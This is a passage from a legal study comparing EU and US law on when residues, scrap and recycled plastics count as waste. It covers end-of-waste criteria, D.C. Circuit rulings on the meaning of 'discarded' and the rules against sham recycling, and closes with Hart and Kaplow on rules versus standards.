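Under the scrap regulation (Council Regulation 333/2011), a merchant with a load of shredded steel like Mayer Parry's must check what goes into it. He cannot use metal turnings that still contain oil, or hazardous waste unless he can prove that treatment has removed the hazard. He must finish all the cutting, shredding, sorting and cleaning that the metal needs before it can go straight into a furnace. Foreign material, such as earth, rubber or glass, may make up no more than 2% of the weight, or 400 kilograms in a 20-tonne load. The load must have no visible oil apart from traces too small to drip, and staff must check it for radioactivity. The merchant then issues a statement of conformity for the load, under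 a quality management system that an outside body has verified.

A load that passes stops being waste when the merchant hands it to the next holder, before any steelmaker has melted it. The regulation therefore moved the boundary from the steelworks, where *Niselli* had put it, to the scrapyard. A load with 2.5% foreign material fails and is still waste when it reaches the steelworks.

The limits on foreign material vary with the type of scrap. Copper scrap may contain up to 2%, while aluminium scrap may contain up to 5% or qualify by its metal yield instead. Glassmakers tolerate far less, and crushed glass may contain no more than 50 parts per million of iron and other ferrous metals.

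The Commission also proposed criteria for recovered paper, but the European Parliament blocked them in December 2013. It objected that sorted paper would cease to be waste before anyone had recycled it. The scrap regulation does much the same for metal, so the EU did not apply this objection consistently.

### Materials without criteria

Most materials have no EU criteria for when they stop being waste. National authorities may then set their own criteria or decide case by case, and two judgments show how much the outcome for the holder can vary.

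In Finnish Lapland, an authority used old telephone poles to support duckboards on a track through wetland. The poles had been treated with a preservative containing copper, chromium and arsenic, and a local conservation association objected. In *Lapin luonnonsuojelupiiri* (2013), the Court of Justice held that even hazardous waste can stop being waste if a recovery operation makes it usable without endangering health or the environment. The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, allowed wood treated this way to be re-used for certain purposes, and the Court considered this relevant to whether the poles were still waste. But it added that they would still be waste if their holder was discarding them, or intended or was required to do so. The Court thus used the test of discarding to decide when waste stops being waste, although legislators had tried to keep the two separate.

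In *Tallinna Vesi* (2019), an Estonian water company treated sewage sludge and wanted to market the result for landscaping. No EU criteria covered the sludge, and Estonia recognised an end to waste status only under criteria set by general legislation. The company wanted the authorities to assess its product individually. The Court of Justice held that the directive allowed Estonia to insist on general criteria, and that a waste holder could not demand an individual decision where no such criteria existed.

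So a country may decide case by case whether a pile of poles is still waste, or refuse to decide until it has written a rule. The second approach is predictable and saves officials from assessing every producer's claims, but clean material can remain waste because no rule covers it yet. *Tallinna Vesi* concerned the directive before its 2018 amendment. The amended directive requires states to take appropriate measures to ensure that recovered material meeting the four conditions is no longer considered waste, which probably makes a blanket refusal harder to defend.

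### The criteria for plastic

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation laying down rules for the application of Directive 2008/98/EC* (2025), a draft published that December, covers thermoplastics, which soften when heated and harden again on cooling, such as polyethylene, polypropylene and the PET in drinks bottles. Plastic would be the first new material since copper to have EU-wide criteria for when it stops being waste. The Commission's research centre had ranked it as the most promising candidate.

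The draft applies only to recycling that keeps the plastic's long molecules intact, either by mechanical steps such as grinding and washing or by dissolving the plastic and recovering it from the solvent. It excludes chemical recycling, which breaks the molecules down, though the Commission would review this exclusion by 2029. Sorting alone does not count as recycling.

The detailed limits are in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Regulation* (2026), which belong to a revised draft from June:

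| Stage | Main requirements in the June 2026 draft |
|---|---|
| Plastic going in | Any source, but no used nappies or similar products without proof of decontamination, and no healthcare waste unless it is non-hazardous and separately collected |
| Hazardous input | Only if the recycler can remove the hazardous substances before or during recycling |
| Plastic coming out | Less than 1.9% foreign material by dry weight, and compliance with chemicals and product law |
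| Checks | A visual inspection of every batch, and laboratory samples at least every six months |
| Later use | Only for making plastic products or articles with plastic parts |

The odd figure of 1.9% comes from the rules on exports. Under the EU's shipment regulation, plastic waste counts as clean and non-hazardous only if contamination is 2% or less. The Commission wanted a different number for plastic that has ceased to be waste, to help inspectors tell the two regimes apart and make it harder for exporters to evade the shipment rules.

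Whether plastic counts as waste has mattered more since 21 November 2026, when the EU stopped exports of even clean plastic waste to countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy states. The ban will last until at least 21 May 2029, according to the European Commission's *EU bans plastic waste exports to non-OECD countries* (2026). Once the criteria apply, a 20-tonne load of flakes with 370 kilograms of foreign material could be a product that the ban does not cover, while the same load with 390 kilograms would be waste and fall under the ban.

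An inspector can't see a difference of 20 kilograms spread through a load of flakes. Staff would look at every batch but weigh the foreign material only in samples. The recycler would sample more often when the plastic varied more or earlier results came closer to the limit. For most batches, then, the statement of conformity would rest on the assumption that the process had not changed since the last sample.

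The exact figure also depends on what counts as foreign material. The European Commission's revised *Commission Implementing Regulation laying down rules for the application of Directive 2008/98/EC* (2026) excludes any thermoplastic that the recycler meant to keep, so a deliberate blend of two plastics could easily pass. The shipment rules are generally stricter about mixtures, so the December draft allowed exports of recycled plastic only if it consisted of one polymer, except for mixtures of polyethylene, polypropylene and PET. The June draft dropped this exception.

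FEAD, which represents the waste management industry, objected that a condition tied to the destination would burden recyclers without necessarily helping the environment. It has a point, since a blend does not become more dangerous when its buyer is in Turkey instead of Germany. But the buyer's location may affect what happens to the blend if it proves unusable, and the Commission worried about that risk.

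Environmental groups were more concerned about the waste used as input. The Rethink Plastic Alliance (2026) wanted to bar hazardous plastic waste altogether and suggested a list of eligible inputs like those used in Estonia, Finland, Portugal and Spain. It feared that doubts about quality would make buyers distrust recycled plastic. The June draft still admits plastic with persistent organic pollutants above the legal limit if pre-treatment can bring them below it. Plastics Europe (2026), which represents manufacturers, supported common criteria but regretted that the draft covered only certain technologies, plastics and applications, which it thought might hinder innovation.

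One restriction revives the argument about OSS's oil. A buyer who burns the recycled plastic, turns it into fuel or uses it as an input for chemical production must handle it as waste, even though it had already ceased to be waste. The same flakes can therefore be a product in one factory and waste in another. Carnwath had called this a "notable (and unashamed)" feature of the Agency's case, and he rejected Burton's view that recovered material becomes waste again when burned. The Commission can defend the restriction more easily than the Agency could, because it is writing a rule about one material and wants to promote recycling over burning. It also wants accurate records of how much plastic has ceased to be waste. But the restriction serves recycling policy, and gives no reason to think that the flakes have become more likely to be dumped.

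### Where the rules stand now

The plastics criteria are running late. The European Commission first intended them to apply from 1 July 2026. Its *Notification* (2026) to the World Trade Organization, dated 6 August, gave October as the planned adoption month. According to Europalov's *Rammedirektiv for avfall 2008* (2026), a Norwegian page that tracks EU legislation, a committee of member-state representatives has since approved a draft, which appeared in the EU's register on 9 November. The draft's recitals keep the 1.9% limit but no longer mention the one-polymer condition for exports. The August timetable gave recyclers about six months between the regulation's entry into force and its application, so they are unlikely to be able to use the criteria before mid-2027.

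National criteria or individual decisions will still determine when plastics outside the regulation's scope stop being waste. The Commission's research centre is also working on textiles and mineral construction waste. It circulated a revised proposal for recycled aggregates on 12 June 2026 (Szombathy, 2026, *Joint Industry Political Response to June 12th JRC EoW Proposal*).

The planned Circular Economy Act may bring a broader change, but only if the European Parliament and the Council adopt it. The recitals to the plastics draft describe the Act as a way to use end-of-waste criteria to increase both the supply of good recycled material and demand for it. BIA's *EU Commission Harmonizes Circular Economy Rules to Reignite Plastic Recycling Market* lists a reform of the criteria among the planned measures, along with mandatory criteria for public purchases of circular goods. *Extended producer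 responsibility* (2026), from the European Parliament's research service (EPRS), adds that the Act could redesign the schemes under which producers pay for the waste their products generate.

The trade news site letsrecycle.com reports in *Leaked EU plans set out EPR reforms and scrap export controls* that a leaked draft contains new rules for a single market in recycled materials and possible restrictions on scrap exports. Those restrictions could be awkward to fit into waste law because steel scrap that meets the 2011 criteria is already a product. A limit that applied only to waste would not cover the cleanest scrap, which European steelmakers presumably most want to keep.

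## The meaning of "discarded" in United States law

Like the European legislators, Congress defined waste in terms of discarding but did not define "discarded". It told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to write the regulations on hazardous waste, which sort industrial leftovers into waste and non-waste by type and by what happens to them. A company or environmental group that objects to a regulation can challenge it before EPA has applied it to anybody. Only the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit, known as the D.C. Circuit, hears such challenges. Its judges therefore compare whole classes of material with the words of the statute, while the Court of Justice in Luxembourg usually considers a particular company's material, such as rock or diesel.

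For forty years the outcome depended heavily on whether the judges found "discarded" clear or ambiguous. Under *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision, a court reviewing EPA's interpretation first asked whether Congress had directly answered the question at issue. If it had, EPA had to follow that answer, which could put a material beyond its authority. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court accepted any permissible interpretation by EPA, even one the judges would not have chosen.

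### Material that never left the plant

EPA took several years to settle on an interpretation. Its interim rule of 1980 treated a by-product as waste if it "sometimes is discarded". A 1983 proposal left out materials that firms used as effective substitutes for raw materials. The final rule of January 1985 was much wider. It treated secondary materials, meaning spent materials, residues and scrap that might be reused or recycled, as waste if a firm disposed of them, burned them for energy, stockpiled them speculatively or reclaimed them. Reclaiming a material means regenerating it or processing it to recover something usable, such as the lead in a dead battery. The rule exempted material that a firm put straight back into the original process without reclaiming it first.

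Oil refiners and mining companies objected that the rule covered materials they had never discarded. A refinery processes hydrocarbons in many interdependent steps, captures what escapes from its vessels and returns it to the process. A metal producer may extract a fraction of a percent of metal from its ore, so it processes the same material repeatedly. It also captures dust containing metal, often to use in a different process on the same site.

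The companies won *American Mining Congress v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* in the D.C. Circuit in 1987. Judge Starr, writing for the majority, began with the ordinary meaning of "discarded", which he took to be "disposed of", "thrown away" or "abandoned". A refinery that pipes stray oil back into its own process does none of these. He gave ordinary meaning "considerable, but by no means conclusive, weight" and looked for confirmation elsewhere.

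Starr relied partly on the structure of the definition. The statute lists garbage, refuse and treatment sludge before "other discarded material", and lawyers usually read general words at the end of such a list as covering only similar things. A House committee had also remarked that industry reclaims much of its waste, and that the reclaimed material was therefore not part of the disposal problem the committee was addressing. Starr concluded that material in a continuous production process had "not yet become part of the waste disposal problem". Later judges on the court repeatedly returned to that phrase. EPA cited other provisions of the statute, but most of them regulated "solid waste" or "hazardous waste" and so could not show what counted as waste. Nine years later, Jacobs found the same circularity in his own proposal.

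Judge Mikva dissented because he thought EPA needed to show only that "discarded" was ambiguous and that its reading was reasonable. He argued that because the statute defines "disposal" to include spilling and leaking, it doesn't matter whether a manufacturer plans to use the material again. The manufacturer's state of mind "bears no necessary relation to the hazards" of his processes. Jacobs made much the same argument about the Italian acid, and it has the same weakness here, since fresh crude oil is hazardous too. The definition of disposal also helps Mikva less than he suggested, because it covers the spilling of "solid waste or hazardous waste" and so assumes the material is already waste.

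His best evidence was a House committee report on the 1984 amendments, which affirmed that materials being used, reused, recycled or reclaimed can be hazardous wastes. A later committee's report may not show what Congress meant in 1976. But if legislators who worked on the statute could read "discarded" to include such materials, it is hard to accept the majority's view that the word was unambiguous.

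### Furnace dust and settling ponds

Three years later the court dealt with a material that had left the plant. Electric steel furnaces give off a zinc-bearing dust that EPA lists as hazardous waste K061. EPA required steelmakers to send the dust for high-temperature metals recovery if it contained at least 15% zinc. Smelters recovered the zinc, leaving a slag. EPA believed it had no power to set standards for this slag. According to Justia's copy of the 1990 opinion, *American Petroleum Institute v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, EPA reasoned that a furnace that recovers metal takes part in production, which is normally beyond the agency's authority, so the dust stopped being waste when it entered the furnace.

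The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenged the exemption. EPA lost again, this time for claiming too little power. According to the summary in the Environmental Law Reporter's *American Petroleum Inst. v. EPA*, the court found that Congress had not spoken precisely about the slag, but that the dust was indisputably discarded before it reached the recovery plant. The steelmakers were sending the dust away under a treatment plan that EPA had prescribed, rather than returning it to their own process. The court struck out the exemption and sent the question back to EPA, which later set limits for 13 metals in the slag, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Steel Mfrs. Ass'n v. EPA*.

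In July 1990, in *American Mining Congress v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, the D.C. Circuit considered sludges that had settled in the waste-water ponds of copper, lead and zinc smelters. The companies argued that they had not discarded the sludge because they might reclaim it one day. Judge Edwards called "discarded" ambiguous and deferred to EPA, whose reading he considered reasonable because such ponds tend to leak and Congress had been especially concerned about them. He confined the 1987 ruling to material "destined for immediate reuse" in an ongoing process. The court still told EPA to explain better why all three sludges belonged on its list of hazardous wastes.

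The facts were less favourable to the smelters than their argument suggests. In a later opinion, the D.C. Circuit noted that the industry had recycled only 31% of the copper sludge and 69% of the zinc sludge. Lead smelters had recycled all of their sludge in the past, but by then were storing it for years while demand for lead fell. Whether the sludge would be re-used was as uncertain as it was for Palin Granit's quarry stone. The American judges reached a similar result, but did so by letting an agency choose.

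### Storage and sale

EPA tried to build on the narrower reading in a 1998 rule for mineral processing. Hazardous residue that a firm meant to recycle would avoid being classed as waste only if the firm kept it in a tank, container or building, or on a properly maintained pad. Residue left on bare ground could become waste after a few minutes. EPA reasoned that the 1987 ruling protected only "immediate" reuse, and so did not cover material that was stored first, however briefly.

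The mining and steel industries challenged the rule in the D.C. Circuit in *Association of Battery Recyclers, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000). Judge Randolph held that "immediate" had meant "direct", as in "my immediate superior". He called it "an extraordinary distortion of the English language" to treat something that somebody saves as thrown away. He gave the example of slag and metal-bearing material that solidifies on the ladles at a smelter. Workers knock it loose at up to 1,900°F (about 1,040°C), and it must cool for many hours before they can crush it and return it to the furnace.

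EPA replied that the two 1990 decisions had made "discarded" ambiguous, so the court should defer to the agency. Randolph answered that a term may be ambiguous in some situations and clear in others. This is true of most words, and it reconciles the cases. It is less helpful to a company, which has to know whether the term is ambiguous in its own situation before it can tell whether EPA has any choice. Randolph accepted that some of the material under the 1998 rule might be more like the sludge in the ponds.

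The 1987 ruling referred to reuse "by the generating industry itself", which left open whether residue sold to another industry counts as discarded. The court answered part of this question in *Safe Food and Fertilizer* (2003), a challenge to EPA's exclusion for materials that manufacturers recycle into zinc fertiliser. Environmental groups argued that a firm discards whatever it transfers to another industry. The judges rejected this reading of the statute, observing that firms have good reasons not to do everything in-house, so a transfer is a poor sign of discarding.

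The judges also upheld EPA's conditions for the exclusion. Under these conditions, buyers and sellers treated the materials more like valuable products than like waste that owners pay to get rid of. Some recycled fertiliser could contain considerably more contamination than fertiliser made from virgin materials, but EPA's data showed that the difference mattered little for health or the environment. Carnwath took a similar view of waste oil four years later, when he refused to require that fuel made from it be identical to virgin fuel.

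*Safe Food* allowed EPA to exclude materials that pass between firms. It did not decide whether EPA had to.

### An exclusion for recyclers

EPA had never fully accepted its defeat in 1987. The D.C. Circuit's *American Petroleum Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2017) recounts that the agency kept the rule that equated reclamation with discarding, apparently because the court had not formally cancelled it. EPA then added exceptions for particular materials and processes, so companies needed an exception to avoid a rule that the court had called unlawful.

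In October 2008, under President George W. Bush, EPA adopted two general ways out. One was for producers who keep control of the reclamation. The other, the transfer-based exclusion, was for producers who send their material to another firm. They could choose a recycler with a hazardous waste permit. They could also choose one without a permit, if they first made reasonable efforts to check that it would really reclaim the material. The producer had to satisfy itself on five points:

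1. The recycling process was legitimate.

2. The recycler had notified the regulators of its operations and financial stability.

3. It had not recently faced enforcement action.

4. It had the skill and equipment to do the work safely.

5. It could properly dispose of whatever was left over.

Other conditions applied once the material was shipped. Firms had to keep records of each shipment, and an intermediate facility could store the material for no more than ten days. The recycler had to reclaim at least 75% of what it took in over a calendar year, so that it could not stockpile the material and then abandon it.

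*The D.C. Circuit Takes a Wrong Turn* (Sullivan, 2019) describes EPA's 2007 study of 208 cases in which recycling had damaged health or the environment. Mismanagement of the material before anyone had reclaimed or reused it caused the damage in 40% of the cases. The recycling took place entirely off-site in 91% of them.

The Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, challenged the 2008 rule in court as too lenient, while industry groups challenged parts of it as too strict. EPA settled with the Sierra Club by agreeing to propose a new rule. In January 2015, under President Obama, EPA replaced the transfer-based exclusion with a "verified recycler exclusion". A recycler without a permit now needed a regulator's approval in advance, whereas the producer's own check had been enough before. The regulator also had to consider the risk to people living nearby, which Sullivan connects with EPA's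 concern about low-income and minority communities. Producers had to prepare for fires and explosions. In Sullivan's account, the three most recent rules followed White House politics, with liberal administrations tightening the standards and conservative ones relaxing them.

### Sham recycling

An exemption for recycling gives firms a reason to describe disposal as recycling. A paint manufacturer could mix a toxic residue into paint that does not need it and sell the paint. EPA calls this sham recycling. From 1989 its officials used a memo listing more than a dozen factors to judge whether a firm was handling a material like a valuable input or a worthless leftover. The 2008 rule reduced these to four "legitimacy factors". The D.C. Circuit's *American Petroleum Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2018) describes how they later changed.

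| Legitimacy factor | 2008 rule | 2015 rule | After the 2017 and 2018 rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The material makes a useful contribution to the recycling process or its product | Firms must meet it | Firms must meet it | Firms must meet it |
| 2. Recycling yields a valuable product or intermediate | Firms must meet it | Firms must meet it | Firms must meet it |
| 3. Those in control of the material manage it as a valuable commodity | Firms must consider it | Firms must meet it | Firms must meet it |
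| 4. The product is comparable to a legitimate one, particularly in its toxic content | Firms must consider it | Firms must meet it | Firms must consider it |

The 2008 factors applied only to the two new exclusions. EPA extended them to all the others in 2015, and the court let that change stand.

Industry challenged the third and fourth factors. The third requires a firm to handle the residue as protectively as the raw material it replaces or, if there is no such raw material, to keep it contained. The companies argued that the D.C. Circuit had ruled out storage requirements in 2000. The court disagreed in 2017, holding that EPA may require containment as long as a firm's failure to provide it would logically suggest that the recycling is a sham. Storing a residue doesn't make it waste, but storing it carelessly can be evidence that the firm doesn't value it. The EU Court of Justice would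 recognise careless storage as an objective indicator of discarding, but EPA went further and made proper storage a condition of legitimate recycling.

The fourth factor compares the recycled product with an ordinary one. EPA gave the example of recycled paint that contains significant amounts of cadmium when ordinary paint of the same type contains none. The obvious inference is that the recycler added the cadmium to get rid of it. The 2015 rule therefore required the levels of hazardous constituents to be "comparable to or lower than" those in the ordinary product, unless the recycled product met recognised standards that specifically addressed those constituents. A recycler whose product failed this test could still show that it posed no significant risk, but had to document the reasons, notify the regulators and keep the documents for three years after the recycling ended.

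The majority struck the factor down because EPA had not explained why a product that exceeded the limit was likely to be discarded material. A recycled product may contain traces of a contaminant simply because removing the last few parts per million is expensive, and the traces may be harmless. The exception for harmless products did not solve the problem, because a legitimate product would still become waste if a firm forgot to file a form. The Court of Justice later took a similar view of the Austrian formalities in *Porr Bau*.

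Judge Tatel dissented on this point. The companies were challenging the rule before EPA had applied it, so in his view the court should have asked whether it worked in most cases and left unusual cases for later. He pointed out that pilots and elevator operators also have to keep certificates. He also cited a 2003 decision in which the court had allowed EPA to presume that certain mixtures were hazardous until a firm showed otherwise. The majority answered that an agency can make such a presumption only if it has good reason to expect that it is usually true of the material.

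The cadmium example supports a rule against large, unexplained differences. The majority was right that EPA had not tied its limit to any level of risk, but it exaggerated when it called three years of record-keeping "draconian".

In March 2018, after both sides had asked it to revisit parts of its decision, the court struck out the fourth factor in every setting and restored the milder 2008 version. Firms again had to consider how their product compared with an ordinary one, but their recycling could still be legitimate if the product failed the comparison.

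### Approval in advance

The 2017 ruling also removed most of the verified recycler exclusion and reinstated the transfer-based exclusion. EPA had defended advance approval by pointing to recyclers' incentives. When recovered material sells for little, a recycler may earn much of its income from the fees producers pay it to take their residues. It then has a reason to accept as much as possible and reclaim as little as it can get away with. Tromans's argument about the owner of worthless material applies equally to this recycler.

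The D.C. Circuit found the theory clever but wanted evidence that recyclers behaved this way. EPA had not tested it with data in its market study. The updated damage study found that 238 of 250 incidents involved third-party recyclers, but nobody knew what share of all recycling those firms did. The judges compared this to knowing that an airline accounts for 94% of crashes without knowing its share of flights, which is not enough to say that it is more dangerous than its competitors.

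EPA explained that it had no better data because most recyclers did not have to report to it. The gap therefore resulted partly from leaving recyclers unregulated, and an agency that must prove a danger before it may supervise anyone could struggle to get that proof. The court accepted that agencies often have to act on imperfect information, but held that "limited data do not justify unlimited inferences".

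The court upheld the rules on preparing for emergencies. The judges thought that a firm unwilling to keep a telephone and a fire extinguisher might not belong in the business of handling toxic and flammable materials. They were more critical of the criterion about people living nearby, which measured how much harm a discarded material would do and so could not show whether anyone had discarded it.

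Sullivan argues that the court broke with its habit of deferring to EPA and that the 2015 rule should have survived. The D.C. Circuit's *Solvay USA Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2015), an unpublished judgment about non-hazardous materials that firms burn as fuel, supports this argument. The court let EPA presume that material one firm transfers to another is waste until someone shows otherwise, reasoning that Congress wanted the agency to err on the side of caution. The 2017 majority required much firmer evidence before EPA could treat transferred material with suspicion.

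EPA reissued the transfer-based exclusion in May 2018 with the emergency rules and a stricter containment standard. The exclusion now also covered spent catalysts from oil refineries, which can catch fire by themselves. The court had allowed this addition because the containment standard dealt with the fire risk.

Environmental groups then brought the challenge that the Sierra Club had put aside when it settled. In *California Communities Against Toxics v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2019), they argued before the D.C. Circuit that a producer who pays a recycler to take a material is getting rid of it, and so discards it in the ordinary sense of the word. They were using ordinary meaning to try to make EPA regulate, whereas the mining companies had used it in 1987 to limit EPA's power.

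Judge Rogers, writing for the court, found that, given the earlier cases, the court could not say Congress had settled the point, so the word was ambiguous and EPA's reading was permissible. Paying a recycler may show that the producer wants to get rid of the material, but EPA had offered other explanations. A recycler may charge a fee because it has few competitors or because it needs to cover the cost of building its plant. EPA also suggested that producers will pay up to the amount they would save by avoiding the waste rules. This explanation is weak, because a sham recycler offers the same saving. The court was satisfied partly because EPA could still consider payment when it applied the legitimacy factors.

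### After *Chevron*

In June 2024 the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, and may not defer to an agency merely because the words are ambiguous. The Court added that earlier decisions upholding particular agency actions under *Chevron* remain precedents, and that their reliance on *Chevron* is not by itself enough reason to overrule them.

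The decisions of 1987 and 2000 should be safe, because in both the D.C. Circuit relied on its own reading of "discarded" and gave EPA no deference. The July 1990 and 2019 rulings did depend on deference. Their results stand as precedents, so EPA may still treat the smelters' pond sludge as discarded and may still exclude some materials that producers pay to have reclaimed. But in a case about a new material, a court would have to decide for itself whether the material is discarded, and could not defer to EPA just because the word is ambiguous and EPA's view is reasonable.

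This could matter a lot if a future administration wanted to reverse the transfer-based exclusion. Under *Chevron*, EPA could have adopted the environmental groups' reading, provided it gave good reasons for the change. Now it would have to persuade judges that paying a recycler is discarding. The 2019 ruling doesn't settle that, since it held only that the opposite reading was permissible. If the courts fix a single meaning, the definition may stop changing with each administration, but EPA will have less freedom to correct a mistake.

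The exclusion is hard to reconcile with the new approach. EPA treats transferred material as a product only if the firms keep records, check the recycler and reclaim enough each year. If such material is never discarded, EPA has no authority to impose those conditions, and if it is always discarded, EPA cannot exclude it. The conditions make sense as evidence of whether a particular firm is discarding its material, and the court treated most of them that way in 2017. EPA could also argue that Congress expressly gave it discretion, which *Loper Bright* still allows, but a power to set standards for hazardous waste does not obviously include a power to decide what counts as waste.

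### One residue under two laws

Suppose a chemical plant is left with a toxic residue containing nickel. It sells the residue under a yearly contract to a separate metal company, which extracts the nickel in a furnace.

An American official would start with EPA's lists. Under the classification that the D.C. Circuit described in 2000, a reclaimed by-product is waste only if EPA has specifically listed it as hazardous. If this one is listed, the plant can still use the transfer-based exclusion, provided that it checks the metal company and meets the other conditions. Whether or not it is listed, the recycling must be legitimate. The answer may also vary by state, because most states run their own programmes and may be stricter than EPA. According to the D.C. Circuit, the industry acknowledged in 2019 that most states had not adopted the exclusion.

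A European official would have no equivalent list to consult. The price would help the plant's case but, after *Tombesi*, would not decide it. The contract would help to show that further use was certain. The plant would then have to show that the residue needed no processing beyond normal industrial practice. It would have a good case if the residue could go into the furnace just as ore does. If somebody had to remove contaminants first, the residue would probably be waste until then.

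If the price of nickel fell and the plant had to pay the metal company to take the residue, the payment would not make the residue waste in the United States, provided that the plant still met the conditions. In Europe the payment would suggest that the residue was a burden. The plant would struggle to show the advantage beyond mere disposal that the Court required in *Brady*, so the residue would probably be waste. The two systems differ most when the residue has become a liability, which is also when Tromans would most expect somebody to dump it.

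The American plant's operator can predict its legal position more easily on any given day, but the ordinary meaning of "discarded" contributes little to this. That meaning firmly protected producers who kept a material within their own process. In other cases, industry and environmental groups both argued that the ordinary meaning supported them, and dictionary definitions could not settle the dispute. The definition that Starr quoted in 1987 included getting "rid of as no longer useful, valuable, or pleasurable", which describes many sales as well as dumping.

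The plant can rely on EPA's detailed lists, percentages and time limits, but these kept changing. About 5,600 facilities were eligible under the 2008 rule, but in April 2014 only 65 were using the transfer-based exclusion. The industry told the court that recyclers without permits had held back because, soon after adopting the exclusion, EPA had begun to talk of repealing it.

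## Can the boundary be written down as rules?

EPA's lists and percentages told American companies more about their legal position than the word "discarded" did, for as long as each version lasted. The European criteria for scrap metal did the same for merchants. If rules work for some materials, legislators could perhaps stop relying on "discard" and write down conditions that settle cases in advance. The case for doing so has three premises:

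1. Legislators can turn the purposes of waste law into conditions that an inspector can observe.

2. They can fix those conditions before the cases arise.

3. The disputes that remain will cost less than open-ended judgment of every case.

Conclusion: The boundary can be written down, and it is worth the trouble.

*Brady* is good evidence that a purpose can be written as observable conditions. An inspector can check the farmer's contracts and tanks, even though he cannot see whether somebody will dump the slurry.

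The scrap regulation shows that conditions can be written before the cases they govern arise. A merchant shredding a load today can apply the 2% limit on foreign material, set in 2011, without asking anyone what "discard" means.

Judging each case is slow and expensive. Four years after Porr Bau first asked whether its soil was waste, it had an answer on the law but still needed one on the facts. A small recycler could hardly afford such a process. According to EUbusiness, the European Commission expects common criteria for plastics to simplify procedures for recyclers, particularly small and medium-sized ones.

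Each of these examples concerns a single material, but the definition of waste has to cover everything. Legislators have had much less success with rules for waste in general.

### Sixteen categories

The Council attempted such rules in 1991, when it adopted a list of waste categories that *Directive 2006/12/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006) carried over. Some entries name things an inspector can recognise, such as lathe turnings, slags and spent filters. Others require judgment. The sixth covers "unusable parts", and the seventh covers substances that "no longer perform satisfactorily". The fourteenth covers products for which the holder has no further use, so an inspector who relies on it must again ask what the holder wants.

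Even the recognisable entries could not work as rules on their own. Lathe turnings are usually waste, but a foundry may melt its own turnings the same afternoon. The directive therefore defined waste by discarding as well as by membership of a category.

The drafters could not make the list complete either. The first entry covers residues "not otherwise specified below", and the sixteenth covers whatever the other fifteen leave out. The entries on industrial residues and unwanted products are so broad that it is hard to think of a discarded object that only the sixteenth would cover. The drafters presumably included it in case they had missed something.

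### The waste catalogue

The Commission also produced a far more detailed list, the European Waste Catalogue, and has revised it several times. The current version, in the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 18 December 2014 amending Decision 2000/532/EC* (2014), has twenty chapters and gives each type of waste a six-digit code. To find the code, a holder starts with the chapters on the industry or activity that produced the waste. If nothing fits, he tries the chapters on oils, solvents and packaging, and then chapter 16, titled "Wastes not otherwise specified in the list". If nothing fits there either, he uses a code ending in 99, for wastes not otherwise specified, from the industry he started with. A car manufacturer may need three chapters for a single factory, because painting, plating and shaping metal each have their own.

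Under the 2008 directive, a substance listed in the catalogue is waste only if it meets the general definition. Sawdust has a code, for example, but the sawdust that a mill sends to a chipboard factory can be a by-product. The European Commission had already described both the catalogue and the sixteen categories as "indicative" in 2007. A holder therefore has to establish that a substance is waste before using the catalogue to identify what kind of waste it is.

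Rules work much better for that narrower task, especially for deciding whether waste is hazardous. The catalogue marks hazardous types with an asterisk and has paired entries for many materials, such as sawdust with and without hazardous substances. The holder chooses between the two entries by comparing concentrations with fixed limits or by testing the material. If the two methods disagree, the test result prevails. The rules still have exceptions, such as not applying the limits to pure metal alloys in solid form, presumably because the nickel in a block of stainless steel would otherwise make it count as hazardous.

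Rules about hazard are easier to write because hazard is largely a property of the material, which a laboratory can measure. Whether something is waste also depends on its holder's situation, and no chemical analysis can distinguish the factory's two drums of solvent. Rules about waste therefore have to describe the arrangements around a material, such as contracts and storage. A holder can fake a contract more easily than he can change the drum's contents.

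### Evaluative words in the conditions

The codified conditions for by-products and for end-of-waste status still contain words that require judgment, such as "certain", "normal industrial practice" and "overall adverse impacts".

In 2007 the European Commission considered classifying residues more simply, by whether they were going to recovery or disposal or by whether they had a positive economic value, but it thought neither test would protect the environment enough. It also rejected any kind of list as impractical to operate and enforce. The Commission thought the law needed a clear line, even though in practice there was no black-and-white distinction, only a wide variety of technical situations with some grey zones. It also had some evidence that authorities in different countries were deciding similar cases differently. It responded with guidance that included a decision tree for officials,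 but the tests underlying the tree still included whether further use was certain.

Applying a numerical limit can still require knowing someone's intent. The draft criteria for plastic limit foreign material to 1.9% but do not count thermoplastic that the recycler meant to keep, so an inspector has to know what the recycler intended before weighing the foreign material.

### Open texture

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained in *The Concept of Law* (1961) why this keeps happening. A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. General words have a core of settled meaning and an uncertain edge. Hart called this "open texture", a term he took from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann.

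Hart thought drafters could not remove the uncertainty at a rule's edge, because they cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not fully decided what they want in the situations they did not foresee. Whoever banned vehicles from the park wanted peace there, but may never have considered whether to give up some of it so that children can play with toy cars. Somebody has to make that choice when a case arises.

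The sixteenth waste category deals with the first difficulty by covering cases that nobody foresaw. The uncertainty about aims is harder to remove, and in waste law it does not come only from unforeseen cases. Since 1975 legislators have wanted both to control discarded material and to get it used again, but have never settled which aim should give way when the two conflict. When the Parliament and the Commission disagreed about the criteria for sorted paper in 2013, both knew what the material was. They differed over how long the controls on it should last, so more foresight would not have helped.

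Hart still thought that rules settle most ordinary cases, and he criticised sceptics who denied this. A bag of kitchen rubbish in a dustbin, for example, is waste on anybody's reading. Open texture makes a complete set of conditions impossible, so the second premise is false if it means that legislators can settle every case beforehand. Legislators may still do well to write an incomplete set and leave the remaining cases to judges.

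### What a rule costs

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, analyses this choice in economic terms. He distinguishes rules from standards by whether they get their content before or after people act. Rules usually cost more to write, while standards usually cost more to use, both for people deciding what to do and for judges later assessing what they did. Since a law is written once but used in every case, rules become more attractive as cases become more frequent.

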